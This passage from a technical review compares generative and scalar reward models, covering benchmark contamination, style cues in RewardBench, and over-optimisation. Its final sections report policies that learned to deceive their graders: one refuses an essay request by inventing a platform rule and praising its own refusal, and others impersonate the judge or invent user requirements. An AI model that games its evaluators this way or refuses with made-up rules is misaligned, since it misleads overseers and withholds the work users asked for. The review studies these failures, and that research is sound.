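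Test answers can also come from language models that wrote training answers. Lambert and colleagues report that in 290 of the 358 items in RewardBench's Chat section, the winning and losing answers come from one of three fixed pairs of models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. A generative or scalar reward model that has learned to recognise the stronger model's style could pass these items with little use of their content. The closest result to a direct measurement comes from Lee and colleagues, whose generative outcome verifier had its largest lead on solutions by the model that wrote the training solutions. This is only weak evidence that generative reward models benefit more than scalar ones when test answers come from a familiar model.

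Finally, the backbone may have read a test problem and its solution in pretraining. This might help a reasoning judge most, because it can write out the remembered solution and compare the answers with it, but a rough check on PPE Correctness shows no such advantage. PPE Correctness consists of five public benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) warn in *RewardBench 2* that reusing such benchmarks risks contamination. DeepSeek-GRM, a reasoning judge, trailed the scalar model with the same backbone on all five.

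Memorisation is also hard to tell apart from ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.83 across eight Llama and Qwen models between their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and their accuracy as judges on RewardMATH. It concludes that stronger reasoners are stronger judges. But RewardMATH's problems come from MATH, so a model that had memorised the solutions would do well on both.

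### Public preference data and RewardBench

The best-documented overlap is in the roughly 80,000 preference pairs used to train the Skywork-Reward models, two scalar models that ranked first and seventh on RewardBench in October 2024. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, report that RewardBench's maintainers alerted them to about 5,000 suspicious prompts. These came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset whose creators gave Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct only the opening of a chat and let it write the user's request. The maintainers suspect that Llama had trained on the RewardBench prompts and was reproducing them, though nobody has confirmed the cause.

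The maintainers supplied a script that searches for shared runs of 7 to 13 words. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own data and on two other widely used collections. The last column assumes that each of RewardBench's 2,985 items counts as one prompt.

| Preference data | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match | Share of RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 | 27% |
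| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 | 23% |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 | 13% |
| Skywork, cleaned | 445 | 460 | 15% |

Preference 700K includes UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, which Mahan and colleagues used for training. However, the count doesn't show which of the dataset's eight parts contain the matches.

The cleaned version omits the matching Magpie Ultra pairs. This removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but two thirds of the affected RewardBench prompts still had a match in the training data. Liu and colleagues then retrained both models.

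| Model | Training data | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Original | 92.5% | 95.8% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 96.2% |
| 8B | Cleaned | 93.1% | 94.7% | 88.4% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| 27B | Original | 93.8% | 95.8% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 96.1% |
| 27B | Cleaned | 94.3% | 96.1% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 98.1% |

Both scores rose by about half a point, though they should have fallen if overlap had inflated them. Removing every matching pair, including those outside Magpie Ultra, gave nearly the same result. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's. The changes are also small enough that they could be random variation between training runs.

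A later test also suggests that familiar prompts did not raise the original 27B model's RewardBench score. On RewardBench 2, which consists mostly of unpublished prompts, Malik and colleagues report 75.8% for the original model and 75.3% for the cleaned one. If familiar prompts had helped the original on RewardBench, it should have scored lower than the cleaned one on new prompts.

The overlap may have been harmless because it covered only the prompts. Llama generated new answers to them, and another reward model, ArmoRM, selected the preferred ones, so the training pairs didn't include RewardBench's answers or labels. Overlap that includes the answers could have a much larger effect. The experiment also didn't change the backbones. If the 405B Llama model was trained on RewardBench prompts, the smaller Llama models used as backbones may have been too.

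### How large an effect overlap could have

Suppose 10% of the test items overlap with the training data, and a reward model judges those items with 95% accuracy instead of 75%. Its total score rises by $0.10 \times 20 = 2$ points. For a comparison between a generative model and a scalar one trained on the same data, the effect on the gap is

$$f\,(b_G - b_S),$$

where $f$ is the share of overlapping items and $b_G$ and $b_S$ are the gains in accuracy on those items. The full two points appear only if one kind gains 20 points and the other gains nothing.

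A two-point change would be enough to reverse RM-R1's 0.5-point gain from reasoning on RewardBench. It would also account for most of the 3.0-point lead that Mahan and colleagues' DPO-trained judge had over the verdict-token judge after UltraFeedback training. The 5.9-point gap Wang and colleagues found between an 8B scalar model and a verdict-token judge is harder to explain by overlap. Even if 23% of RewardBench overlapped with their training data, as in the original Skywork set, overlap could produce nearly all of the gap only if the judge got every overlapping item right and the scalar model gained nothing. That would raise the judge from the scalar model's 74.1% to 79.9%, just below its actual score of 80.0%.

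This arithmetic assumes that overlap is spread evenly. RewardBench averages its four sections, so a Chat item has about four times the weight of a typical Reasoning item. A few dozen overlapping Chat prompts could therefore affect the overall score more than the same number spread evenly across the benchmark.

### The cue in RewardBench's mathematics subset

RewardBench's mathematics subset has 447 items. Each pairs a reference solution written by a person with an incorrect solution generated by a language model. Lambert and colleagues weight the subset so that mathematics and code count equally within the Reasoning section, which makes it an eighth of a score averaged over the four sections.

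Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, object that the right and wrong solutions differ in how they are written as well as in correctness. The right solutions were written by people, who often skip steps, while the wrong ones come from a version of GPT-4 without alignment training and spell out more of the working. A reward model can therefore separate them by style. One that favours terse solutions will score high, and one that favours detailed solutions will score below chance.

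Lambert and colleagues' results show both effects. The code column averages six programming languages.

| Reward model | Kind | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | Scalar | 98.7% | 96.1% |
| OpenAssistant Pythia, 1.4B | Scalar | 95.1% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | Prompted judge | 76.3% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Prompted judge | 61.1% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompted judge | 40.6% | 77.6% |
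| Beaver, 7B | Scalar | 8.7% | 60.5% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | Scalar | 4.3% | 63.7% |

The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model is only slightly better than chance on code, yet it beats GPT-4 by 19 points on mathematics. The DeBERTa model ranked about 19 of the 447 mathematics pairs correctly, where guessing would give about 224 with a standard deviation of 11. Reversing its verdicts would give 95.7% accuracy, so it must be responding to something that almost perfectly predicts the label. It is very unlikely to be checking the mathematics and then choosing the wrong solution.

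Below-chance scores therefore suggest a strong style preference that favors the wrong answers, such as a learned preference for longer answers. This could also explain why Mahan and colleagues' scalar model fell below 50% on the Reasoning section after training on UltraInteract. If it scored 60% on code, a section score of 42% would mean it scored only 24% on mathematics. Their reasoning judge's 16.4-point lead over the verdict-token judge comes from the same section, so it needs confirmation on a test without this cue.

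Generative judges can also score below chance, as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. But scalar models have both the highest and lowest scores, and a group of them can look better or worse than a group of generative judges depending on which styles the scalar models prefer.

The code items may contain cues too. The DeBERTa model got all 164 Python items right but only 1 of the 164 C++ items, a gap that a difference in programming skill can't plausibly explain.

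The mathematics cue can't explain the verdict-token judge's lead in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Even with the whole Reasoning section excluded, the judge leads by an average of 6.1 points with the 8B backbone and 4.7 with the 3B.

### RewardMATH and its own biases

Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH to remove the cue. According to *AceMath* (2024), both test sets draw on the same 500 MATH problems, but RewardMATH presents a correct solution rewritten by GPT-4 alongside nine incorrect solutions by language models. A reward model passes an item only if it scores the correct solution highest of the ten.

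*AceMath* reports accuracy above 95% on RewardBench's version, while most reward models score about 30% or lower on RewardMATH. Much of that drop comes from RewardMATH's stricter rule, which requires the correct solution to outrank all nine wrong ones. A model with an independent 87.5% chance of ranking the correct solution above each wrong one would pass only $0.875^9 \approx 30\%$ of items. The change in the models' ranking is better evidence of a cue. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* shows the 1.4B Pythia model near the top on RewardBench, but on RewardMATH it falls below a Beaver model that came last on RewardBench.

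RewardMATH is itself biased against judges that give whole-number ratings. Most prompted judges outside the GPT-4 family score close to zero, well below the 10% expected from random scores, because they give correct and incorrect solutions the same rating and a tie counts as a failure. Scalar models almost never produce exact ties. Side-by-side comparison or voting would remove much of this penalty.

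The shared problems also affect Razin and colleagues' experiment, in which scalar models trained on RewardMATH beat verdict-token judges on RewardBench mathematics. The training set had 1,000 pairs, with at most nine per problem, so it covered at least 112 problems. RewardBench uses all but 53 of the 500 problems, so at least 59 of the training problems also appear there unless the researchers removed them. Random sampling would make the overlap far larger. The scalar models may have memorized which final answers were right. That would fit the conjecture that scalar models gain more from familiar prompts, but testing it would require comparing accuracy on the shared and unshared problems.

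### New prompts

Malik and colleagues took about 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They compared the prompts with twenty common benchmarks and kept only those without overlap. Most of the other 30% or so come from an existing dataset about when a model should refuse, and they wrote the rest themselves.

In most of the new test, a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Scores are about 20 points lower than on RewardBench; the original 27B Skywork model falls from 93.8% to 75.8%. The format alone could account for 11 of those 18 points, because a model that wins 93.8% of its comparisons would beat all three wrong answers 83% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The new test also covers harder skills, such as following an instruction to avoid a particular letter, so unfamiliar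 prompts may not be the main reason for the drop.

The two kinds of model are interleaved in the ranking:

| Reward model | Kind | Average | Mathematics | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 84.1% | 77.6% | 98.4% |
| LMUnit, Qwen 72B | Generative | 82.1% | 72.7% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 79.5% | 89.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | Scalar | 78.4% | 77.0% | 96.4% |
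| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 27B | Scalar | 75.8% | 70.5% | 93.2% |

The mathematics results are very different from those on the original RewardBench. Here, language models wrote both the right and the wrong solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the best scalar model by 12 points. Gemini is also much stronger than the judges tested in 2024, so removing the cue explains only part of the change. The scalar models do better on Focus, where the wrong answers were written for a slightly altered prompt.

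Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each generative judge and reported the better result, which favors those judges because scalar models don't get that choice. The leading scalar model could have been helped by its timing, since it came out a month after the benchmark, when the benchmark's prompts were no longer secret.

The ranking changes more clearly on RMB, though its prompts come from a public collection of conversations. The RewardBench scores come from *Skywork-Reward*, and the RMB scores from Zhou and colleagues. The versions of the two prompted judges may differ slightly between tests.

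| Reward model | Kind | RewardBench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 27B | Scalar | 93.8% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | Scalar | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| InternLM2, 20B | Scalar | 90.2% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 86.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 86.7% | 73.8% |

The 27B Skywork model leads GPT-4o by 7.1 points on RewardBench but trails it by 13.6 on RMB, so a RewardBench ranking can be a poor guide to results on another test. This reversal doesn't show that generative judges hold up better in general. Gemini 1.5 Pro, also a generative judge, drops nearly as much as the Skywork model from RewardBench to RMB, and RMB's GPT-4-based labels may favor GPT-4o.

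Developers may also have tuned their models to RewardBench without copying any of it, by keeping whichever data and settings raised the score. Removing duplicate prompts does not address this. Malik and colleagues trained 17 scalar models themselves, and those models' scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench correlate at 0.97. The correlation is weaker for other developers' models, which the team reads as a possible sign of such tuning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) finds that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores go with worse results in reinforcement learning. *reWordBench* also raises concerns about overfitting to standard benchmarks.

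### Checks for a careful comparison

Searching for shared runs of words takes little compute but is crude. A rule that flags any seven consecutive shared words would match "Can you tell me how to make chocolate chip cookies?" with "Can you tell me how to make a kite?", a different request, and miss "What's a good recipe for chocolate chip cookies?", the same request reworded. Embedding matching catches more rewordings by converting each prompt to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and flagging pairs with similar lists. It also flags prompts that merely share a topic, so someone has to inspect the matches.

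The number of overlapping prompts found depends strongly on the matching rule. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) requires either an exact match or both a shared run of words and a shared specific element, such as a title or named person. This rule removes only 27 of 12,999 training prompts. The paper avoids matching on single words because long writing prompts share many generic expressions.

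When new prompts aren't available, a benchmark can use the validation split of an existing dataset, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) does. Developers usually leave that split out of training, which reduces overlap with the training data, but the test is still in-distribution for any model trained on the rest of the dataset.

Overlap with pretraining data is harder to search for, because few developers publish the text they trained their backbones on. Evaluators can instead compare accuracy on problems published before and after the training cutoff. If a backbone's training data end in December 2024, they can't include a problem first published in March 2025. A sharp fall in accuracy at the cutoff suggests that the model memorized some of the older problems, provided that the older and newer problems are equally difficult. The comparison has to use the latest cutoff among the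 backbone, the preference data and any teacher model that wrote rationales.

A separate check for built-in cues is to run a model that can't do the task, such as a classifier that sees only length and formatting. If its accuracy is far from 50% in either direction, the test set contains a cue.

The most direct way to check a comparison between formats is to report the gap separately for flagged and unflagged items. Suppose a judge leads a scalar model by 8 points on the 20% of items flagged for overlap and by 5 points on the rest. Its overall lead is 5.6 points, and overlap accounts for 0.6 of those points if the flagged items are otherwise similar to the rest.

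## When the policy moves away from the training data

The tests in the earlier sections use fixed sets of answers. When a reward model guides selection or training, its errors don't cancel out, because the answers it rates highest are kept. Losing an underrated answer has little consequence, but an overrated one stays, and reinforcement learning makes it more probable.

Suppose a reward is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If we sample 16 answers and choose the one with the highest reward (best-of-16), its reward is on average about 2.5 above the mean, and half of that increase is true quality. Now suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that adds 20 to its reward. The phrase appears in the 16 samples for fewer than 2% of prompts, so it rarely affects the choice. Best-of-5,000 almost always chooses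 one of the few answers that contain it, and the average quality of the chosen answers is about 0.8 above the mean, compared with 1.2 for best-of-16. Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because a policy can learn to use such a phrase in every answer.

Researchers look for over-optimisation by comparing two scores. The proxy score comes from the reward model being optimised, or from a model trained in a similar way. The oracle score comes from an independent evaluator that stands in for true quality. If the proxy score keeps rising while the oracle score falls, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the reward model.

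### How far best-of-n moves the answers

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, gives the size of the shift that best-of-n causes:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be the share of the model's possible answers that a given answer outranks. Choosing the top-ranked of $n$ candidates makes that answer $n u^{n-1}$ times as probable, since the other $n-1$ candidates must all rank below it. For the winning answer, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so the average logarithm of the factor is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With 16 candidates, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so scalar and generative reward models produce the same KL for the same number of candidates (ignoring ties).

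Wang and colleagues tested GRAM and its baselines with best-of-n sampling, using up to 244 answers per prompt, a KL of 4.5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the answers to prompts from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. The answers that scalar models chose had high proxy scores but weaker oracle scores. The baselines' oracle scores began to decline at a KL of about 3, or roughly 54 answers per prompt, while GRAM largely avoided the decline. The baselines included plain verdict-token judges, so replacing the scalar head isn't enough to prevent over-optimisation.

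Both graders in this test are scalar reward models. The proxy was trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, the same source as the tested models' training data, so a high proxy score partly measures agreement with another scalar model. The oracle was trained on AlpacaFarm preferences, which suit the AlpacaEval prompts. If the oracle's scalar format biases it, the bias probably favours scalar models, which makes the generative models' better oracle scores more convincing. But the oracle also makes errors, and at a KL of 4.5 the policy's responses may fall outside its training data too.

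The same team trained a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and over-optimisation appeared sooner. With the baseline reward models, oracle scores began to fall early in training while proxy scores rose, whereas both rose with GRAM. GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with those of a baseline system. The policy won 4.6% of comparisons before PPO training, 5.3% after training with a scalar model and text loss, 6.8% with a plain verdict-token judge, and 12.6% with GRAM. The plain judge's lead over the scalar model is about a dozen answers and could easily be chance, but GRAM's lead is too large for that.

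The judges' rewards also came from comparing each answer with a reference, the policy's own most likely answer to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding improvement over a reference makes training more stable. A developer could test how much of the benefit comes from the comparison format by giving a scalar model the same reference and using $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}))$ as the reward.

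### Turning comparisons into rewards

*RRC* directly tests whether better ranking leads to better reinforcement learning. Its scalar and generative models were trained on the same 40,500 HelpSteer3 comparisons, although the generative models' training data also included the annotators' written feedback as rationales. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the generative model ranked answers much more accurately than the scalar model. Most of that advantage disappeared when its verdict probabilities were used as rewards.

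The paper attributes this to a mismatch between comparing and scoring. Reinforcement learning needs rewards that reflect how much better one answer is than another, but the probability of a verdict reflects the judge's confidence. After the judge writes a rationale favouring one answer, the probability of that verdict is usually close to 1, whether the answer is slightly or far better.

The next step in training can make this worse. These experiments use GRPO, which standardises the rewards within each group of answers, as DeepSeek-GRM's training did with groups of judgments. Suppose four answers all beat the reference, with probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 0.997. Their advantages become about 0.9, −0.3, 0.9 and −1.5. Differences of a thousandth or two, which may be noise, therefore produce a full-sized update.

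Having the judge write a numerical score creates another problem. *Think, then Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, notes that the next-token loss treats scores as unrelated categories. If the correct score is 5, predicting 4 is penalized about as much as predicting 1. The Bradley-Terry loss works on a continuous score and always indicates whether to raise or lower it.

*RRC* instead uses only the verdicts. In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares the policy's sampled answers with each other, and each answer's reward is its number of wins. In anchor-guided ranking, the judge compares each sampled answer with a fixed set of anchors, which are answers from a reference policy, and the reward is the number of anchors it beats. Both methods can take a majority vote over repeated judgments. If the verdicts in self-competitive ranking are circular, RRC looks for the ordering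 that overrules the fewest votes.

The table gives results for 8B reward models and a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench use language models to grade open-ended answers, and MATH-500 has an answer key.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
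| Judge with rationale, verdict probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Judge without rationale, verdict probability | 35.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Judge, self-competitive ranking | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Judge, anchor-guided ranking | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Judge, anchor-guided ranking with 8 votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

With verdict probabilities, the reasoning judge leads the scalar model by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and trails it slightly on the other two benchmarks. Anchor-guided ranking without voting leads the scalar model by 6.2, 8.3 and 5.8 points on the three benchmarks. The gain on MATH-500 is especially useful evidence because a policy can't raise its score there by matching a grader's preferences.

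These results don't yet show that the judge's better ranking causes the gains. Counting wins could help any reward model by limiting the influence of extreme scores, and the comparison didn't include a scalar model whose scores were converted to wins. A scalar model can rank eight samples or compare them with anchors just as easily.

Ranking also captures how much answers differ less well than the paper suggests. If the judge ranks four answers consistently, they earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether they are nearly identical or very different. Anchors can reflect larger gaps, because several anchors may lie between two answers, but they save computation only if there are few of them. Comparing eight samples with eight anchors takes 64 judgments, compared with 28 for every pair of samples.

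### A generative value model

Some reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, also train a value model, or critic. A reward model rates a finished answer, whereas a value model takes an unfinished answer and predicts the average reward the current policy will get by continuing it. The right prediction depends on the policy, since a strong policy may correctly finish a solution that a weak one would get wrong. Changes in value help assign credit to individual steps during training. In one example, the value of a mathematics solution dropped from 0.6 to 0.1 when the policy dismissed a valid answer.

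*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared a scalar critic with a generative one. The generative critic reasons about the partial solution, then writes a whole number from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. The researchers trained both critics on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, and measured their mean squared error both on that set and on other datasets.

| Test data | Shift | Scalar critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
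|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500 | Easier problems | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Harder problems | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA | General science | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's relative advantage is more than twice as large on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, as it is in distribution, on DeepScaleR. The scalar critic's error is still lower on AIME 2024 and GPQA than on DeepScaleR, possibly because the policy fails most of the harder problems, which makes its chance of success easier to guess. MATH-500 is the only dataset on which both critics get worse, with the scalar critic's error nearly doubling and the generative critic's rising by half.

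The generative critic also receives more information, because its prompt states the policy's size and recent average success rate. In a separate comparison on the original data, removing these hints and the instruction to infer the policy's ability raised its error from 0.051 to 0.058. The hints may therefore explain a good part of the 20.3% reduction. They could matter more on a new dataset, where the usual success rate is different.

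A critic needs to be trained. GPT-5, prompted with the same hints, had an error of 0.129, more than double the trained generative critic's. Prompted models do far better as reward models than as critics, because judging a finished answer doesn't require knowing what a particular policy would write next.

In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% with the scalar critic and 50.2% with GRPO, which has no critic. Nearly nine-tenths of the 1.5-point lead over the scalar critic came from two small competition sets. Each training step with the generative critic used about 2.1 times the resources of a standard PPO step.

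Reasoning can make numerical predictions more accurate on unfamiliar inputs, and this finding carries over to reward models. Resistance to over-optimisation doesn't, because the rewards came from checking final answers and the value estimates were only a baseline subtracted from them. Errors in such a baseline make the updates noisier but don't, on average, change which answers training favours, whereas errors in a reward model change what the policy is trained to do.

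### Judges that accept wrong answers

The clearest measurements of over-optimisation come from tasks with an answer key. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge that was asked whether a solution was correct and answered Yes or No without reasoning. The table shows results for the smaller policy over 150 training steps.

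| Judge | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Stronger judges limited the damage but didn't improve accuracy. When rewarded for correct answers, the 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its flat or falling accuracy in the other runs. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even with correct rewards. Some of the errors the judges accepted were simple. For example, the 7B judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

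*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports the same pattern with a plain language-model judge. The policy learned to write comments that impersonated the judge and to claim that problems were flawed. Reward rose as accuracy fell, so a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

### Do reasoning judges delay over-optimisation?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against judges with and without reasoning. The judges were Qwen3 models of different sizes. A much larger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the answers in the judges' training data from 0 to 9 and later graded the policies on 1,000 new prompts. The default reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Every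 judge in the table read one answer at a time, and an agreement score of 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with the grader | Policies' scores from the grader |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
| No reasoning, 14B, with the grader's criteria | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rise, then collapse |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation first | 85.9 | Keep rising |
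| Reasoning, 8B, imitation first | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Larger judges without reasoning delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented it. Agreement with the grader on fixed answers poorly predicted collapse, since the 4B reasoning judge agreed with the grader less than either 14B judge did.

The scores rose sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps because the policies had found a way to deceive the grader. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, a Llama-3.1-8B policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The grader accepted the rule in its reasoning and scored the answer 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. Their judging prompt already included an instruction to penalise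 such tricks, and further changes to the prompt didn't help.

The deception also worked on a different grader. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A person who wanted an essay would presumably prefer an actual essay to the policy's output. In this experiment, the reasoning judge mostly shifted over-optimisation to errors that GPT-4.1 shared, rather than preventing it.

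Comparing answers didn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues trained another policy with a pairwise reasoning judge and rewarded each answer for its share of wins against the other samples, much like self-competitive ranking in *RRC*. That policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, again with the help of deceptive text. It invented requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

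Policies did better when their judges reasoned at greater length, as scored by the same grader. Policies trained with judges that wrote about 43 tokens over-optimised more than those trained with judges that wrote about 200, and policies did best on average with judges that wrote about 980. With 1.7B judges, reasoning raised the policies' peak score and softened the later decline but did not prevent it.

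### The opposite result in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that verdict-token judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges on a short-story writing task. They trained a 32B grader on pairs of Reddit stories, with votes as labels, and used its verdicts to train judges with 0.6B to 14B parameters. During policy training, the judge picked the better of two new stories, and a DPO update used that choice directly, without converting it into a score.

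At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the grader on fixed story pairs more often than the verdict-token judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-token judge reached the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Between the peak and the end of training, policies trained with verdict-token judges lost an average of 60 points, and those trained with reasoning judges lost 130. In one run with a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its rating from the grader fell from 803 to 501. Only the directions of these changes can be compared, because the two ratings are on different scales.

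A more accurate judge could train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training, and the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the later version with 82.3%. Testing on fixed pairs can't show whether a judge's errors fall on answers that a policy will learn to produce.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and Liu and colleagues also saw policies collapse with judges trained that way. Scores kept rising only when the judges had first learned to imitate the grader's reasoning. In both experiments, the policies that scored best were trained with judges that resembled the grader. The grader for the stories was a verdict-token Qwen3 model, like the judges that did better in that experiment, while the other grader, gpt-oss-120b,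 reasons before it scores. If a judge and a grader share a weakness, a policy that exploits it would score higher without giving better answers.

A small check supports this concern. A different Qwen3 judge compared stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred those from policies trained with verdict-token judges in only 42 of 80 cases. Policies could also get high ratings despite writing repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of a policy trained with a verdict-token judge opened with the same line.

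Neither experiment trained a policy with a scalar model, so they can't show whether generative judges resist over-optimisation better than scalar models do. A more informative test would train scalar, verdict-token and reasoning models on the same labels, use each to train a copy of the same policy, and grade the results by human judgement or against an answer key. Grading would need to continue throughout training, because the policies may rank differently by peak score than by final score.
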